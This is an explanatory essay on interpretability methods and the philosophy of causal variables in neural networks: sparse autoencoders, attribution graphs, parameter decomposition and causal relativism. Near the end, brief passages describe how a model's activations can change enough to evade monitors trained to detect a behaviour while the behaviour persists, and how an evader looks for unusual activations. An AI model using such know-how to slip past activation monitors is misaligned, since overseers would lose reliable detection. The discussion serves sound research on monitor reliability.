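The overlap also does less harm when few features are present. With one feature, ReLU removes the negative readings and leaves the right answer, but with two features of equal strength, each reading is half what it should be.

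### How a sparse autoencoder chooses its features

A sparse autoencoder applies the assumption of few features to thousands of directions at once. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its two steps as

f(x) = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, f(x), and the function σ sets most of them to 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds up the results. The sum, x̂, should be close to x. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants b_enc and b_dec to reduce the loss

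L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f(x)) + α·L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. S penalizes using many features or large strengths, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions need the last term to reactivate features that have stopped becoming active.

In a common version called TopK, the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths and sets the rest to 0, so whether a feature is on also depends on the strengths of the other features. A feature can have the same weighted sum for two activations but be on for the first and off for the second, because more of the other features have higher values for the second.

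The standard loss for a sparse autoencoder depends only on how accurately and sparsely it reconstructs the activation, not on how the network's later layers use that activation. Mueller and colleagues therefore call sparse autoencoders correlational.

Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect of the sparsity penalty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and would describe it with the single feature "blue square".

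Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths. Describing a blue square with two separate features, each at strength 1, gives a penalty of 2. Describing it with a single feature of length 1, halfway between those directions, requires a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41. Both descriptions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the loss is lower with the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

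It is also unclear whether these features are variables or values of variables. A shape can't be both blue and red, so "blue", "red" and "green" look like three values of one variable, colour. Likewise, the nine combinations look like nine values of a single variable. Treating each value as a separate variable repeats the mistake of having one variable for a train on the left track and another for the same train on the right.

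The features an autoencoder finds depend on the dictionary's size, the sparsity penalty and the training data. If every square in the data were blue, nothing in training would encourage the autoencoder to separate "blue" from "square". The features also depend on the random seed, which determines the initial encoder and decoder weights.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature often becomes several narrower ones, an effect called "feature splitting". In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

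Absorption is a related problem, where a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases where both apply. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". If the direction for "lion" already includes the information that the word starts with L, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by leaving the general one off. The general feature's "off" state then covers "lion" as well as words that don't start with L. A researcher who switched this feature off to remove first-letter information would leave that information in place for "lion".

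Leask and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size would give "canonical" units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

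Features from the larger dictionary that had a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller one tended to reduce the smaller dictionary's error when added to it. The dictionary with 1,536 features had 657 of these, including one for the phrase "make sure". The 768-feature dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs where that feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just describing it more coarsely.

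Adding features that were more similar to those in the smaller dictionary tended to increase the error, because the smaller dictionary then represented the same information twice. Removing the matching features from the smaller dictionary could avoid this. But some of the larger dictionary's features resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations like "blue square".

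Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It rewrote each as a sum of about four directions from a dictionary of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included directions for science, famous people, Germany, space and words starting with a capital E. In a test with 1,000 features, a language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

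The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may contain something that their parts don't capture. A direction can also be the sum of two others and still have its own role in the network. But the experiments are strong evidence that making a dictionary bigger won't eventually produce exactly the right features, since the small dictionaries left things out and the large ones contained combinations. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

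### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

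Autoencoders trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, each with a different seed, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the features without a match were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted when it would be active with a score of 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. The feature it was paired with in the other autoencoder's dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was about 0.1. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably not have found the first feature.

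In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to measure how often each feature in one autoencoder's dictionary reappears in the others. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity to it of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

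The results also depended on the type of autoencoder.

| Type | Active features per activation | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

JumpReLU sets a feature to 0 unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Training the TopK autoencoders for longer reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at around 8%.

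Unstable features contribute less to what the autoencoder captures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features were active about 2.4 times as often, but the larger number of unstable features removed more than made up for that difference.

The unstable features from different runs also lay in roughly the same subspace. To see how this could happen, the researchers made artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but found different directions in the plane in each run. The method missed directions that were known to exist in this experiment, but in a real network there may be no fact that favours one set of directions within such a plane over another.

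Stability is useful evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although automatically generated descriptions of the features could score well. But a stable feature may still be the wrong variable. If the sparsity penalty favours a "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", every seed could produce the same combined feature.

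### Curved sets of activations

Some quantities don't seem to correspond to individual directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the day, the temperature or a colour. They found the ring of weekdays described in the previous section and a curved surface for colours. Such curved sets are often called manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues say it is still an open question whether they fit the strict mathematical definition.

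When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the probabilities of related words changed smoothly. This shows that position in the ring's plane affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses the curve itself, because a straight line between neighbouring days stays close to the circle. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two neighbours is 0.90 from the centre.

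Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on the same model. The autoencoders used many features to represent a curve. Most of these features responded to one stretch of the curve, and several often covered overlapping stretches. Two or three features could have been enough, because that many directions can span the plane or space that contains the curve, and the same few features would then describe every point on it. When the curve represented years, some features were active once every ten years and indicated the last digit, while others indicated the decade.

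If each day has its own feature, switching on "Thursday" while "Wednesday" stays on puts the activation 1.80 from the centre of the circle, far from the activation for any normal day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why changing a single feature often fails to control a model reliably. They also suggest that it helps explain the dependence on the seed, because a curve can be divided into overlapping stretches in many equally good ways.

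On this view, a researcher should treat the day of the week as one variable with seven values, and the features as parts of it. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups of features by measuring which ones are often active together and which exclude each other. They recovered groups for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, since many features respond to a mixture of things. Grouping features by when they are active also doesn't show that the network uses the group as a unit. Researchers would need interventions to test that.

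### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have built causal models with features as the variables. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls them attribution graphs. Each graph shows how, for a particular prompt, features contribute to one another and to the next word.

A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Sparse autoencoders describe a layer's state, but Ameisen and colleagues wanted features that could take over the MLP's computation. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the activations at each layer and predicts the MLPs' outputs:

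a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + D_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's features. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. The prediction for layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ, includes contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier layers. Training reduces the difference between each prediction and the MLP's real output, and again penalises the use of many features.

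Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built from a transcoder with 10 million features gave the same most likely next word as the original in 50% of cases. The test included only prompts for which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so the figure would probably be higher with easier prompts included.

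To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer that exactly makes up for what the features miss. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where information moves. The corrected model reproduces the original's output on this prompt only because they built it to do so.

Suppose an MLP output is 5 and the features supply 4.2 of it, leaving an error term of 0.8. If a change in an earlier layer reduces the features' contribution to 2.2, the graph still adds 0.8 and predicts 3, although the part of the network that produced the 0.8 may also respond to the change.

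In the graph, the amount one feature contributes to another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The contributions to a feature add up to its value before the threshold is applied. For the problem 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of groups of features in the original network. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last column but kept the correct tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last column would have given 92, so the exact digits are weaker evidence than the separation between the paths.

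In a broader check, they compared how strongly features influenced one another in the graphs with what happened when they removed the earlier feature from the network. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers, especially for the size of the effects.

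These checks support the graphs as a source of hypotheses about short causal steps, but they are weaker evidence for a whole chain of causes. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the most effect. They also kept attention fixed, so a graph can miss the main cause. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had determined this. For a request to write malware in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

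The graphs also depend on other choices about variables. Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym they were studying. This applies proportionality to an effect they had already chosen. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried did this well enough in general. When they looked for a feature that makes Haiku say "during", they found none that was active on all twelve prompts they tested.

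The number of steps between cause and effect also depends on the transcoder. For an analogy between capital cities, a transcoder that treats each layer separately produced a chain of seven features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original network may have the intermediate steps. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended this work.

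### Predicting effects and finding what the network uses

If changing a feature has exactly the effect that a graph predicted, then the feature predicts what happens under that intervention, but the network may not compute with it.

The blue square example shows why. Two hypothetical networks both have separate directions for "blue" and "square", each with a strength of 0 or 1. The first outputs blue + square. The second outputs ReLU(blue + square − 1), which is above 0 only when both are present.

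| Blue, square | Output of the first network | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

Removing a combined "blue square" feature takes both networks from the bottom row to the top, and a researcher could predict this correctly in either case. But only the second network responds to the combination. In the first, removing "blue square" is just a convenient name for changing two things at once. To tell the networks apart, the researcher also has to change "blue" and "square" separately.

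A transcoder raises the same problem on a larger scale. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder that reproduced every activation in its training data perfectly might still use a different mechanism from the network's, and might then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The network with the idle unit in the previous section is the reverse case, because a researcher could control its output through a quantity that the network normally doesn't use.

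Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. They use refusals as an example. If a model's activations predict when it will refuse a request, this shows only an association. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, this shows an effect on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. It is harder still to establish what would have made the model refuse on one particular occasion.

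By this standard, a sparse autoencoder on its own describes the activations, and a good label shows that someone can predict when a feature is active, but neither establishes a cause. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which alternatives can't be distinguished using the evidence. For the unstable features, these include different choices of direction within the same subspace. A researcher could then make a causal claim about the subspace without claiming that any one direction in it is special.

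The 2026 work on feature geometry and stability also suggests that groups of features and the subspaces they span are often better candidates for causal variables than individual features. But a researcher still has to divide a subspace into values, such as Wednesday and Thursday.

### Looking for units in the weights

The features discussed so far all describe activations. Parameter decomposition instead breaks up the network's weights, since these determine what the network does with its activations. It aims to write the weights as a sum of components, each as simple as possible, so that only a few matter for any given input. Ameisen and colleagues list one version, attribution-based decomposition, among the approaches that have had some initial success on a small scale.

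Suppose one layer has two inputs and two outputs. Its first output is 2·x1 + x2, and its second is x1 + 2·x2. One way to split the weights is to give each input its own component:

- Component A adds 2·x1 to the first output and x1 to the second.
- Component B adds x2 to the first output and 2·x2 to the second.

Another way is to use the sum and difference of the inputs:

- Component C adds 1.5·(x1 + x2) to both outputs.
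- Component D adds 0.5·(x1 − x2) to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

Both pairs add up to the same weights, so someone who knew only the weights couldn't choose between them. If the layer only receives (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first pair is better, because each input needs only one component. If it only receives (1, 1) and (1, −1), the second pair is better for the same reason.

Each component also groups the activations into states differently. For component A, two activations are the same state if they have the same x1. For component C, they are the same state if they have the same x1 + x2, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) count as one state.

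The components should add up to the network's own weights, so a researcher can remove one and observe the real network without it, instead of relying on a transcoder that may work by a different mechanism. But removing a component changes how the layer responds to its inputs, so it is like replacing the gate for D2 in the four-input circuit rather than an ordinary intervention on a variable.

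## Is there a fact about which variables are right?

Researchers can split a layer's weights or activations into components in more than one way without contradicting any measurement. If two researchers choose different splits, is one of them wrong?

Suppose a bank's neural network reads the incomes, in thousands, of two people applying for a joint loan. In one layer, one unit holds the first person's income and another holds the second's. The network approves the loan if the two incomes add up to more than 100. Ruth describes this layer with two variables, the first income and the second. Omar uses the first income and the total. Both descriptions contain the same information, because the second income is the total minus the first.

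They both test their models on a couple earning 60 and 30.

| Intervention | Incomes afterwards | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 30 | 90 | refuse |
| Ruth sets the first income to 80 | 80, 30 | 110 | approve |
| Omar sets the first income to 80 | 80, 10 | 90 | refuse |
| Omar sets the total to 110 | 60, 50 | 110 | approve |

Ruth and Omar each predict their own results correctly, but Ruth concludes that the first income is a cause of the decision. Omar concludes that it isn't, because raising it while the total stays the same means lowering the second income. Each can also predict the other's results by translating them, so no further intervention on the layer will prove either model wrong.

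The same thing happened with B1 and D1 in the four-input circuit. But Omar's variables are weighted sums of the units, so allowing only linear maps doesn't exclude them. Allowing only rotations would exclude them, because his two directions aren't perpendicular, but it would also exclude features in superposition for the same reason.

### Variables as the investigator's choice

On one view, variables are an investigator's choice, made before causal inference begins. Investigators can use formal methods to work out what follows from a set of variables, but not to choose the variables or check that they mean what they're intended to mean. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán similarly argued in 2016 that whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, over what period and by what means. "Changing the first income" is unclear in the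 same way, since Ruth means a change that keeps the second income fixed and Omar means one that keeps the total fixed.

The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that statistical technique can't replace knowledge of where the data came from. His example was John Snow, who investigated cholera in 1854 by going door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. Researchers studying a language model could similarly define each variable in ordinary words, have people check samples of text against the definition, and publish the definition and the checks with the code. "Helpful" and "helpful without creating legal risks for the company" are different variables, and readers need to know which one the researchers measured. Another language model can do most of the labelling if people check a hundred or so of its labels.

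Checking could matter in the loan case too. Suppose Ruth had worked out what the units hold from forms on which the first person nearly always earned more. The unit she labels "first income" might then hold the higher income instead. Her interventions wouldn't reveal this, because she sets the unit directly, but she could find out by looking at forms where the second person earns more. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here the unit, from its content, here somebody's income. Ruth could be right about what the unit does but mistaken about whose income it represents.

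If other people can't apply one of the definitions, or get different labels when they do, that counts against it. If both definitions pass this test, a supporter of this view would accept both and say there is nothing left to decide.

The results can be matters of fact even though somebody always chooses the variables. Whether a unit tracks the first income or the higher one doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, although whether a text is helpful partly does. Agreement about labels isn't enough to establish a causal variable either, since people could agree perfectly about which texts are formal even if formality has no effect on the network.

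Changing an attribute is also harder than labeling it. In 2025 David Reber and colleagues wanted to measure how single attributes of a text affect the score it gets from a reward model, a model trained to rate answers. They had a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, but the rewriting changed other things as well. They corrected for this by rewriting the texts twice, so they could compare texts that had all been through the rewriter.

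Further experiments can also expose a mistake that no labelling would reveal. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used interventions to trace a language model's factual knowledge to particular layers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that these results didn't predict which layers were best to edit when changing a fact. In 2025 Wang and Veitch found that, for edits meant to make a model more truthful, random locations could work as well as the ones researchers had singled out. More interventions corrected the mistake, though someone who thinks variables are subjective could fairly cite this history as evidence that interventions are hard to interpret.

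### Variables as part of the network

Others think the network itself limits the choice of variables. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that succeeds on new inputs has captured regularities in its training data, and that researchers can find the resulting structure inside it. They call the ideal explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer, and not just the outputs it predicts, match the network's own on a given set of inputs.

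Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with an argument from the philosophy of science. If a theory predicts new observations extremely well, its success would be a miracle unless it were roughly true and the things it describes existed. Likewise, a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. They then extend the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations represent something, it would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the network's own. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

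This is a good reason to think that a very successful explanation is roughly true, but not that only one explanation is. Ruth's model implies activations of 60 and 30. Omar's implies a first income of 60 and a total of 90, and he subtracts to get the 30. Both match the network exactly, which is no miracle because they contain the same information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could forbid the subtraction, and then Ruth's model would do better on the layer-by-layer test. But they themselves say that a network's variables are generally not neurons, and a rule this strict would forbid even rotations.

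They could appeal instead to natural divisions that many networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several theories that predict this, including the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks develop more similar representations as they get larger and better at prediction. To test this in the loan case, a researcher could train more networks on the task. If they all kept only the total and discarded the separate incomes, that would be evidence for treating the total as the natural variable. But any network that holds the two incomes in separate units also contains their total as a weighted sum, so finding separate incomes in every network wouldn't count against Omar. Such agreement can show what information networks keep, but not which coordinates we should use to describe it. The results also depend on the search method, since autoencoders with different random seeds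 find partly different features in the same network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think understanding is closely related to compression, so they might prefer the shorter explanation. Omar's model gives a shorter account of the decision because the decision depends only on the total, while Ruth's gives a shorter account of the layer because each unit copies one number from the form. So the variables that give the shortest explanation depend on which part of the network we want to explain.

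Explanations depend partly on people's theories and purposes. For example, a researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are sparse and linear. By choosing a TopK or JumpReLU version, the researcher also assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. How precise an explanation must be depends on whether the goal is to steer the network roughly or to guarantee its behaviour.

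But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is something in the network that an explanation can get wrong, even if nobody can put it into words. They discuss possible "alien concepts" that would matter to a network's computation but that no human could understand. Someone who requires every variable to have a definition in ordinary words couldn't use such a concept, even though changing it would change the output.

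Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study mechanisms within mechanisms, from ecosystems down to molecules, and don't treat any one level as more real than the others. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and intervene. The comparison with biology doesn't quite fit Ruth and Omar, who describe the same layer at the same level of detail. The proposed standard does apply to them, but we can use it to choose between their descriptions only when we know what the description is for.

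### Causes relative to a range of possibilities

In *Actual Causation*, McDonald (2022) argues that a causal model is accurate only relative to a range of possibilities, which she calls a "modal profile". She imagines Yablo's pigeon, which pecks only at red things, at a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet chip. If we hold fixed how the factory works, a chip that wasn't scarlet would have been cyan, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. If the chip could have been any colour, the pigeon might still have pecked. A variable with the values "scarlet" and "not scarlet" is therefore accurate only for the first range of possibilities. Franklin-Hall's "scarlet or cyan" variable also covers every case in the factory.

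McDonald concludes that causation is a three-way relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. She calls this view causal relativism and compares it to simultaneity in special relativity, where two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference.

McDonald thinks we can't avoid the relativity by putting every possibility into one enormous model. One problem is that almost everything would then be a cause of almost everything that came later. A car parked near Seattle in 1932 would be a cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, because physics doesn't rule out the car travelling through a wormhole to Wuhan and killing the first patient.

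Also, some systems don't fit into a single causal model. She takes an example from Daniel Hausman and colleagues, in which a piston sits on top of a cylinder of gas and a water bath controls the temperature. If the piston is locked, its position determines the volume, and the volume and temperature determine the pressure. If the piston can move, the weight on it determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the volume. Unlocking the piston therefore reverses the causal relation between volume and pressure. An ordinary intervention can't represent this, because it leaves the other variables' equations unchanged. A modeller can describe the cylinder with two models, but each assumes a background condition that the other rules out.

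Ruth and Omar no longer contradict each other once they specify what can vary. If the couple have different employers, a rise for one doesn't change the other's pay, so the first income makes a difference. It makes no difference if they share a fixed sum from a family firm, because a rise for one then means a cut for the other. This explanation goes slightly beyond McDonald's view, because Ruth and Omar differ in what they hold fixed during an intervention as well as in what they consider possible.

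A relativist could use payroll records to find out which situation this couple is in, and therefore whose causal claim applies to them. The other claim would still be true of the situation it describes.

These claims are relative to a purpose but still objective. If the couple want to know whether a pay rise for one of them would get them the loan, their purpose determines which possibilities matter. The answer then depends on the network and on how their employers set their pay, whatever the couple would like it to be. Once the modal profile is fixed, McDonald writes, "it is in no sense up to us what causes what". She accepts that the answer to a causal question can depend on the background, but still holds that it is independent of minds and language.

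A researcher's purpose can do more harm if it affects the answer as well as the choice of question. A researcher who wants to steer a model might call an interchange-intervention accuracy of 80% a good match, while one who has to guarantee the model's safety might call it a failure. They can avoid this dispute by reporting the 80% without judging it. Some philosophers also include norms in the definition of causation, to explain why situations with matching equations can seem to have different causes. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald (2023) proposes a requirement on models that handles such situations without norms.

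A drawback of relativism is that very odd things can count as causes if we hold enough fixed. In another of McDonald's examples, the Prince of Wales promises to water a plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. Suppose the greenhouse is open only for the two minutes when the palace puts out biscuits in a distant room, and the prince always keeps his promises unless there are biscuits. He will then either eat biscuits or water the plant, but not both, so eating biscuits caused the plant's death. If he could have done both, the plant might have survived even though he ate the biscuits. So we need to know whether he could have done both, not just that he ate biscuits "rather than watering the plant".

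McDonald accepts both verdicts. She suspects that people prefer causal claims that hold in most everyday circumstances, because they can use these claims without keeping track of things like greenhouse locks. A relativist can similarly criticise contrived variables in neural networks because those variables may be of little use on new inputs.

### Many patterns with the same effect

Some critics think that multiple realisation poses a deeper problem for causal explanations of neural networks. Many different internal patterns can carry the same concept or produce the same behaviour. For example, researchers have found that a model's behaviour can stay the same while its activations change enough to evade monitors trained to detect that behaviour.

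Networks can also compensate for damage. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues removed layers from Chinchilla 7B, a language model, while it was recalling facts. Some layers had a large direct effect on the answer, but removing them changed the final answer much less, because other parts of the network typically restored about 70% of the original output. Suppose a layer adds 10 to the score for the right answer, and later layers add 7 more than usual when it is missing. Removing the layer then lowers the score by only 3.

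A researcher who removed that layer and looked only at the output could wrongly conclude that the layer hardly mattered. But this is a familiar problem with backup causes, like the two rocks thrown at a bottle. A causal model that includes the later layers as variables can predict both that the score falls by 3 when those layers can respond and that it falls by 10 when a researcher holds them at their usual values.

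Multiple realisation is a more serious problem for variables tied to a single pattern. The loan network approves couples earning 60 and 50, 80 and 30, or 5 and 106. A variable for whether the incomes are exactly 60 and 50 would miss nearly all the approvals. Omar's total covers them all, and it is the proportional variable if the decision is the effect to be explained.

The total works because the patterns have something in common that we can identify without first looking at the decisions. If all we knew about a set of patterns was that they produced a certain behaviour, grouping them into one variable would explain that behaviour no better than Franklin-Hall's long list explained the pigeon's pecking. A researcher would have to find something else the patterns share, such as a direction that later layers read. If they share nothing else, they may produce the behaviour by separate routes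 that each need their own causal explanation.

A monitor's reliability also depends on the range of possibilities. Researchers may have tested it only on ordinary inputs, but someone trying to evade it will look for activations that ordinary inputs don't produce. If the monitor detects nothing in such a case, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.
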